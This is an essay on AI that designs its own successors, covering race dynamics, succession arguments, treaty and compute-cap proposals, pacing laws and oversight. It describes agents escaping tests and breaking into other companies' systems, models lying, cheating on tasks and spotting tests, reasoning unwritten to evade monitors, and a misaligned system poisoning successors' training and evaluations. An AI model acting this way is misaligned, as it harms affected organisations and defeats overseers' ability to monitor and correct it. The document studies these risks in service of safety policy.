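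How hard that would be depends on how much the companies want to win. If winning were worth only 105, racing against a company that held back would bring 94.5, which is less than 98. Each company would then hold back if it were sure the other would too, so an agreement would mainly need good inspections. If winning were worth 120, the agreement would also need penalties. Bostrom worried that signatories might cheat in secret, and that strict enforcement could lead toward a global totalitarian system.

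Even if somebody would eventually have built superintelligence anyway, a leading developer that keeps going can make it arrive earlier and with less testing, because it puts pressure on its rivals and shows them what is possible. A developer that joins the race because it is more careful than the others also has to stay more careful while trying to beat them.

Pachocki wrote that his company's focus on self-improvement did not mean that greatly speeding up AI research was the right collective choice, and he called for international coordination. The rivalry argument may explain why a company keeps building, but it doesn't justify governments leaving the race alone.

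### Machines as worthy successors

Some people would welcome machines that out-design us even if the machines replaced us. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture instead of our genes. They would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, and humans would gradually fade away like elderly parents. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

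Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued in talks and interviews that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority controls the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He thinks people should prepare for this and could take pride in it. The writer Daniel Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it decide the future.

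Many people who hope that AI will carry on humanity's work imagine a future that still includes people. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning behind speakers' opinions on AI risk. Five speakers thought superintelligence could protect humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Four thought machines could carry life from Earth into space, because they can hibernate and repair themselves. Only one described AI as an extension of life's resistance to entropy. People could have the protection and the space travel without giving up their own future.

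Sutton's argument is mainly a prediction, and an inevitable outcome can still be bad. The prediction is also uncertain, since people have sometimes restricted a technology without a world government.

The comparison with children is more appealing, but parents can usually expect their children to share many of their feelings because they share a biology and an upbringing, and nothing guarantees this for machines. A machine could be superb at designing AI while pursuing no goal that people would consider worthwhile. It might also have no experiences at all, in which case a galaxy full of such machines would contain nobody to enjoy it. Faggella's standard rules out such successors, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and passing the design threshold would not provide one.

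Defenders of succession reply that preferring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice, like preferring one's own race. They are right that a conscious machine's happiness could matter as much as a person's, but that is a reason to treat such machines well if they exist, not to let them replace people who want to go on living. To justify replacement, defenders would also have to show that humans and machines could not share the future, or that machines would use it so much better that people should give it up.

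The case for succession also conflicts with Bostrom's case for speed. He counted only people who already exist, so by his measure a world where happy machines had replaced everyone would be a total loss. Someone who counts the happiness of machines not yet built would also have to count people not yet born, and on the earlier figures that would be a reason to wait decades rather than months.

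## The case for not building them

Most opponents of successor design would still let people use AI to drive cars, write software or look for drugs. They worry about AI designing new AI systems because a mistake in the design becomes part of the system that will do the next round of design, and perhaps the next round of testing too. If an AI designs a bad drug, by contrast, doctors can still find out in trials that it doesn't work.

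Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that letting AI do this work fully autonomously was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) pairs his remark with a calmer one from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who pointed out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Both can be right, because Thickstun was describing models that assist people, while Aguirre was describing a loop that no longer has people in it.

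### How successor design could go wrong

Ord listed several dangers of AI that designs better AI, and Chan and colleagues described similar ones. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, so some of the people building these systems share the worries.

Ord expects the loop to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Suppose a safety question takes a year to settle, with six months of research and six months of watching the system in use, arguing about the results and changing the rules. If AI did the research instantly, settling the question would still take six months. If AI also made capability research ten times as fast, those six months would bring five years of progress at the old rate, compared with one year of progress during the original wait.

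The best reply is that AI can speed up safety work too. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem, and they expect defences in computer security to advance about as fast as attacks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky cofounded, doubted that the first AI systems able to do research would be clever enough to solve alignment quickly. Cleverer systems would be more likely to solve it, but building them means taking the risk that the research was supposed to remove.

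That is a reason not to rely on automated safety research, but such research could still be useful. It should help most where people can check the answer, as with a repair to a security hole, and least in judging whether a new system has good goals, because nobody has a reliable test for that.

Successor design also gives one misaligned system a way to influence all the later ones. An AI that does AI research may write the training code, choose the examples, score the answers and help design the tests. If it had goals that its makers hadn't noticed, it could reward answers that fit those goals and design tests that don't check for them. Its successor would then have the same goals and do the same work on the next system. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the development of successors. It might also happen without any plan, if a system that tends to cut corners gives high scores to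 others that do the same.

Developers can make this harder by having unrelated models check each other's work, or by comparing the new model's judgements with those of an older model they trust. But models trained on similar data may miss the same errors, and somebody still has to investigate when they disagree.

Finding faults in AI research becomes harder as people do less of it. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could lose both the expertise and the opportunities to find them. A researcher who no longer runs experiments gets less practice at noticing when a result looks wrong, and new staff may never learn to. Even an expert can't catch a mistake in a decision that two AI systems made between themselves. Companies could keep some research in human hands for practice, much as airlines make pilots practise in simulators. But this would slow them down, and a company racing its competitors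 has little reason to accept the delay.

Larger jumps between models are also a problem because people often learn to manage a technology from its milder failures. A company that jumps from a weak model to a very strong one may skip the models that would have failed mildly. In 2026, AI agents from several companies acted outside their tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a British bill that followed. OpenAI disclosed the first incident in July, and a member of parliament introduced the bill in September. Two months is very quick for lawmakers, but the bill hasn't become law. If a much stronger generation of AI arrived every two months, lawmakers would always be responding to a system that developers had already replaced.

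Finally, faster progress makes a small lead more valuable. Suppose two companies' systems double in capability every year, and one company is three months ahead. Its system is then 19 percent more capable. If both companies progress ten times as fast and the gap remains three months, the leader's system is 5.7 times as capable. Chan and colleagues think that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it.

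Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the opposing view. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. If they are right, world domination is less likely, but war could still break out, because a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent may act as rashly as one that really is about to lose it.

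### Whether everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares made the most extreme claim, arguing in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, it will kill everyone.

Scher and colleagues give much of the reasoning for not building such AI. Developers train a neural network to behave well instead of writing goals into it, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it would do in a very different situation. A superintelligence whose goals left out human survival might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The hardest alignment problems may also appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

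The first step is well supported. Companies have tried to stop their models from lying to users and cheating on tasks, and the models still do both. The step from there to certain extinction is much weaker. These failures show that training is unreliable, but also that developers can find some faults while they can still correct them. The argument depends on whether a system that people can switch off has the same kinds of faults as one they can't. If it does, practice on weaker systems will help, but otherwise success with them could make developers too confident.

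Many experts put the risk much lower than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10 percent would be unacceptable, because governments require the nuclear industry to take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A supporter of Bostrom's argument would answer that AI could justify more risk than a nuclear plant because it might lead to a cure for ageing.

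### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word call to ban the development of superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* has more than 71,000 signatures. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

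Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed, denied that the statement was a ban in the usual sense and said it only asked for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could meet its conditions. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or what evidence should persuade them. If researchers could learn whether superintelligence is controllable only by building something close to it, the prohibition would block the evidence needed to lift it. If they could learn enough from weaker systems, the prohibition would act as a safety requirement, as Russell said.

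The condition about public support is easier to check, and it addresses Häggström's complaint that developers would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed. It also lets the public refuse a system that scientists consider safe. That is reasonable, because even a perfectly controllable superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

### A treaty that rivals could check

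A month after the statement, Scher and colleagues published a draft of the international agreement that such a prohibition would need. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council. The coalition would restrict the chips used to train AI systems and the research that improves those systems, but people could keep using existing AI.

The chip rules depend on the number of calculations in a training run:

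| Calculations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is 10 to 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ calculations used to train leading models at the start of 2025. To enforce it, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

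The limit on chips would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. At a threefold gain each year, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, and Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible. They therefore want to ban research into more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and inspectors would interview them to check that they weren't doing it secretly.

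The draft lists its own drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers over computers and researchers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows down every company except its favourite.

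Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous for freedom, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could leave as few as one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is close and controllable, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks it is far away, since the new government powers would take effect immediately and the danger might never come.

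The agreement might also fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, others might catch up within a couple of years. A country could hide a project, or openly abandon the agreement and use the chips it still had. The draft allows members to go beyond sanctions and disrupt such a project. Doing that to a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

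TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports a simpler objection from American critics of the Future of Life Institute, who say its efforts would slow innovation and let China get ahead. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, and warn that an American race could provoke it to start. A treaty binding both countries would largely meet the objection, but an American ban alone would not.

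Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of AI research. After that point, controlling the training of new models would not be enough, because existing models could help people get around the hardware limits. Governments would also have to monitor how people use AI, which would be much more intrusive. So the longer governments wait for stronger evidence of danger, the more surveillance a ban would require.

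### Powerful tools instead of successors

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed a way to keep most of the benefits of AI without building superintelligence. He argued that the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy (acting with little human direction), generality (doing many kinds of work and learning new ones), and high capability (matching or exceeding the best human experts). Systems that lack at least one of these properties are easier to manage, and he called them "Tool AI" if people could reliably control them.

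His plan would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers could avoid these rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe. Regulators would also license AI systems in tiers and require guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed the most dangerous ones.

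Here is how the plan would treat some different systems. The last row is not one of Aguirre's examples.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | At driving | Existing regulation |
| Modest personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary liability |
| Expert adviser that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary liability |
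| AI that can do all expert work by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict liability and the toughest licensing |
| AI that only designs better AI | Yes | No | At designing AI | Unclear |

The narrow criterion describes the last system. That system could pass the design threshold without the generality that triggers the strictest rules, and then build a successor with all three properties. Aguirre partly closes this gap by saying in a note that it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. That ban should be central to the plan. He also warns that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, so an AI that is very good at designing AI might not stay narrow for long.

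Caps on computing would provide a second barrier. Aguirre's proposal would limit the total computing behind any model's output to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement, and the speed of any system to 10²⁰ calculations per second. He roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 model needed about that speed to solve certain puzzles as quickly as a person, so the speed cap would keep a similar system from thinking much faster than people do.

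The chips themselves could help enforce the caps. A chip that replies very quickly to a signed message from a monitoring station must be near it, because no signal travels faster than light. Authorities could also license a chip for a limited number of calculations at a time, then stop a model by refusing to renew the licence. Aguirre admits that such caps will get harder to maintain as hardware becomes cheaper, and that better algorithms may make them irrelevant, but he thinks they would still give people valuable time.

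Within these limits, developers could combine a general AI of roughly human ability with narrow systems that are better than any person at particular tasks. People would understand how the parts worked together and make the important decisions. Where the system acted by itself, its makers would have to estimate the probability of failure and justify that estimate. Aguirre hopes they will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. So far, such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. He answered his own question about whether people could manage powerful tools with a "clear...maybe".

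### Whether tools would deliver the cures

AI tools have already done useful work in medicine. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. That is far below 10²² calculations, so even the stricter draft agreement would have let researchers train it without approval. The drugs zasocitinib and rentosertib came from AI that designs drugs, not from AI that designs its own successors.

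For a single drug, the loss from using only tools might be small. In the earlier example, if tools cut discovery from four years to two, patients would get the drug after 12 years, compared with 10 if discovery were instant.

The loss could be much larger for medicine as a whole. Amodei expected millions of AI researchers to speed up major discoveries tenfold, whereas Aguirre would rather give better tools to the millions of existing human researchers. If Amodei is right and better tools would only double the present rate, fifty years of medical progress would take 25 years with the tools instead of 5 with AI researchers. At the current death rate, roughly one in seven people alive today would die during those extra 20 years.

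Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still the better bet, because almost everyone would eventually benefit, whereas rushing could kill everyone or cause a war in which the cures were no use. This overstates how many people would benefit if the wait lasts decades. If we count only people alive now and assume the cures would let people live for centuries, a 20-year wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by at least about 14 percentage points. Removing a 10 percent risk would not be enough. To justify the wait, opponents need to estimate a higher risk or count people who are not yet born, and most do at least one of these.

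Tools have dangers too. A system that designs medicines may be able to help design a pathogen. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an AI with expertise in virology, even if it is narrow and only answers questions.

### What a ban would have to cover

Lawmakers have started to write bans but have had trouble deciding what to prohibit. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

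*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes in its definition of superintelligence any AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This may be too broad, because a court could decide that it covers models already in everyday use. It may also be too narrow. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but this part of the definition would not cover an AI that was better than people only at designing AI. The bill's pause might stop such an AI for a while, but its permanent ban might not apply to it.

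The British bill defines superintelligence by its ability to get around human authorities and seriously damage national security. This definition describes what opponents fear, but testing whether a system meets it would be very dangerous. The bill therefore also restricts "precursors", the resources developers would need to build one. More than 70 members of parliament and peers support a ban, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government does not consider a ban the right approach.

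The American bill would normally need President Trump's signature. The day before its sponsors announced it, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He seems to have meant AI in general, since he also ordered his administration to replace the word "artificial" with "super" in its documents.

Andrea Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI drafted the British bill, rejects a slower pace as a compromise. He writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the danger of extinction. That could be true only if nobody used the extra time to improve alignment, build defences or negotiate a treaty. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last for decades, think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

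## The case for building them only at a limited pace

Some people think machines should be allowed to help design their successors, but only under conditions and no faster than people can check the results. They expect large benefits from AI but think that letting machines do this work without people involved would be too dangerous. Amodei, who holds this view, argues that the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build the machines, so slowing down can reduce it.

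The idea gained support in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training and that developers might have to slow down while society prepared (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

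The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). This was less than many headlines suggested. Whether to use the tools would be decided later, so people who disagreed about how close the danger was could still sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that without early preparation, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

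Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself.

### A law with a waiting period

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. He rejected a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) describe the outline's five parts in more detail.

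| Rule | When it applies | Who decides or checks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before each frontier training run, before internal use and before release | The company, with independent auditors | The company assesses the dangers and discloses serious incidents |
| Testing | When a company has a frontier model to test | A government agency or testers it licenses | The model undergoes tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators can block its release or further training |
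| Embedded evaluators | All the time | Outside experts working inside the company | The company gives them access like an employee's, as banks do for their supervisors |
| Waiting period | When a new model is significantly more capable | An agency, which can extend the wait | For about 60 to 90 days, the company does not use the model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work |
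| Capability thresholds | When a model reaches a set level of ability | An agency, which sets the levels | The company shows matching improvements in safety before it trains or deploys the model further |

The waiting period is the rule aimed most directly at successor design. Amodei compared it to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

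The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation of AI takes to develop. Suppose each generation doubles capability and takes either six months or one month when the newest model helps with the work. If nobody works on the next model during the wait, every generation takes longer by the full length of the wait. In practice, people and older models would keep working. The last two rows of this table assume that they do, and that each model works half as fast as the one after it.

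| | Six-month loop: new generation time | Growth in a year | One-month loop: new generation time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6 months | 4 times | 1 month | 4,096 times |
| 60 days, work stops | 8 months | 2.8 times | 3 months | 16 times |
| 90 days, work stops | 9 months | 2.5 times | 4 months | 8 times |
| 60 days, older models carry on | 7 months | 3.3 times | 2 months | 64 times |
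| 90 days, older models carry on | 7.5 months | 3 times | 2.3 months | 35 times |

The wait has little effect on the pace of progress while the loop is slow and a large effect once it is fast. It also rules out a mathematical singularity, just as a minimum generation time does. Anthropic's 14 days would slow progress much less. Even if work stopped completely for those 14 days in every cycle, the one-month loop would still produce 256-fold growth in a year.

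Ninety days may still be too short for people to keep up. In the earlier example, settling a safety question took six months of watching a system in use, even when AI did the research instantly. A one-month loop would produce six new generations in that time. A 90-day wait would reduce that to one or two, which is far better, but people would still be studying a model that had already been replaced.

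The rule also depends on the words "significantly more capable". Ten improvements of about 7 percent each double a model's capability, and a company could argue that none of them was significant. One policy that Chan and colleagues suggest governments consider would address this by limiting how much capability may rise within a given period. If the limit were a doubling every six months, it wouldn't matter whether a company reached it in one step or ten. But regulators would need a way to measure capability that companies accepted and couldn't easily manipulate.

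### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as such a measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments, so a lower number is better.

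Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which people could raise as safety methods and human abilities improved. If perplexity and other evaluations showed that a company's model had reached a limit, the company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. At the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people could monitor what the model was doing.

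Pachocki suggested that one milestone might be a better tool than today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he did not specify the exact milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman also did not explain what would happen to a company that crossed a limit.

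Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but criticised the measure for leaving out reinforcement learning, the training on scored tasks that follows pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His figures, given by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, use pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and Anthropic's combined score on many tests of ability.

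| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a serious flaw for anyone worried about successor design, because reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks like writing code and running experiments. A model could pass the design threshold without any change in its loss.

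Kaplan's second objection was that companies could manipulate the number. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports his argument that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The developer would lose almost nothing by evading the limit this way.

He also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents, since a model that can get a high score by cheating may learn to cheat. Its recent models with more pretraining also did better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, though this is less reassuring because the models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

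Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how much progress would continue under a cap. He estimates that among models whose developers publish their weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), capability rose about 52 percent as fast at the same perplexity as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies would move staff and computing to whatever the cap didn't cover.

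OpenAI can fairly answer that it never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan also conceded in its favour that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He would also measure a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure is the closest to the design threshold but the hardest for outsiders to check, because the evidence is inside the companies.

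### What outsiders can see

A company can use a new model to help design the next one months before the public hears of it. A safety test just before release may therefore come after the model has done the design work that worries people. Chan and colleagues suggest having independent testers evaluate models before companies use them internally, or placing inspectors inside the companies. They compare this with how the United States supervises nuclear plants and banks.

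They also want companies to report standard figures to governments and auditors, which would serve three purposes:

- To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, governments need to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and which steps hold up progress.
- To notice one starting, they need to know what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are improving.
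- To judge the risk of losing control, they need to know who decides to give AI more of the work, how people supervise it and what has gone wrong.

Current laws require little of this. Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting either covers internal AI research inadequately or fails to specify the figures that companies must report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 does require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state summaries of their assessments. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require published safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover testing inside companies because it exempts research. None of these laws requires a company to report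 how much of its AI research is done by AI, or to get permission before a new model starts work on its successor.

Requiring more written reports might not help much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its real decisions. He thinks any company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. He prefers embedded evaluators, but says companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that when the research group METR reviewed Anthropic's pace of development, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A law could require companies to show such evidence to inspectors in confidence, as banks do.

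Computing centres are another place to look when direct evidence is missing. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments oversee centres that run automated AI research, and prepare ways to pause particular jobs without shutting down the whole site. They also recommend developing ways to check that companies and countries are keeping to an agreement. These are some of the tools the July letter's signatories would need.

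### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, the cofounder of an AI video company, similarly argued that if the November plan's rules apply only to frontier companies with large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut others out. UA.News describes a draft bill promoted by Anthropic that leaked in October. One of the company's lobbyists then promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November essay proposed leaving states free to go further and keeping companies liable for harm, but critics have good reason to judge the company by the bills it supports.

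The plan would exempt companies far behind the frontier, which makes it less useful for keeping out start-ups. But it would affect a rival about to catch up, so the definition of "near the frontier" matters a great deal. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while people are arguing about AI rules in public.

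Other critics, writing on the social network X, accused Anthropic of missing its own schedule and then calling the delay restraint, so that the law would make competitors wait for it to catch up. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but outsiders can't tell from this why the company delayed.

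If every company waits 90 days, a leader that is three months ahead stays about three months ahead, but the lead is worth less because capability grows more slowly. When capability doubles every month, a three-month lead is an eightfold advantage. When it doubles every four months, the same lead is only a 1.7-fold advantage. The rule would therefore hurt a company that expected to win a fast race and help one that feared losing it.

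### Rivals who keep going

A voluntary slowdown gives each company a reason to cheat, and competitors who agree to slow down together may also break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses the legal risk. A statute would largely solve both problems inside the United States, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, published methods and proven shortcuts, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate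 it.

In a less favourable case, China would lose nothing by this and keep its old speed. If a 90-day wait stretched the time between American generations from six months to nine, American progress would slow by a third, and China would close a gap of six and a half months in about 20 months, which leaves some time to negotiate. If the loop took one month instead of six, the same wait would cut American progress by three quarters, and a rival with an equally fast loop would close the gap in about nine months. A faster loop therefore makes the wait better at slowing an explosion, but also makes it riskier for America to pass such a law alone. China's shortage of chips makes it less likely to keep its old speed. Amodei's September plan included export controls and talks with China, and the American and Chinese governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

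### The power to stop research

Amodei's proposed agency could block training runs, set the capability thresholds and extend the wait. Le Pogam also objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed aligning the officials who would hold this power. Chan and colleagues warned that a government could use such power to punish a company that criticised the president or to help a favoured one.

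Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving officials less discretion. A fixed 90-day wait for everyone is hard to abuse, but it expires even if testers find a serious fault on day 89. An agency with the power to extend the wait could deal with the fault, but it could also invent a fault to justify a delay. Published criteria, a requirement to give reasons and a quick appeal to a court would help, although judges would have to rule on technical evidence that few people understand.

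### Whether pacing ends in the same place

People who want a ban object that slower development would still lead to superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar answered Amodei's essay with "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that the companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of machines much smarter than they are. Not building such machines is the only plan he knows that avoids handing over control and isn't at least as bad in some other way.

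This objection is strong against the waiting period on its own, because the wait always ends and the next generation begins whatever people have learned. It is weaker against thresholds that a company can fail to meet. If nobody ever found a way to monitor a more capable model, OpenAI's first limit would in effect become a permanent ban. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and Amodei promised to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

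According to Mowshowitz, Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. A threshold can stop a company only if someone who gains nothing from the next model judges the evidence. Amodei's plan would give that job to a public agency, while OpenAI's plan does not yet assign it to anyone.

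## How near machines are to out-designing people

A law that sets limits near the design threshold can work only if someone can tell how close machines are to it. By late 2026, AI could beat skilled researchers at many well-defined parts of AI design, and it made the companies using it much faster. But there was no evidence that any AI could do the whole job of such a company by itself.

The difficulty of passing the threshold depends on whether the machine has to beat one expert or a whole organisation, and on whether people may help it. Each version suggests a plain test:

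| What the machine has to do | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat one expert without help | An AI and several leading researchers get the same design problem, budget and deadline, and judges see whose changes improve a model most | Passed on many problems with a clear score, but not on choosing the problem |
| Beat an organisation with human help | Two similar groups of researchers each build a model on the same total budget, one using the latest AI and the other using ordinary software | Very probably passed, though no company has published such an experiment |
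| Beat an organisation without help | An AI makes every decision about a new model, while a company's staff build a rival on the same budget without AI | No sign that any AI could pass |

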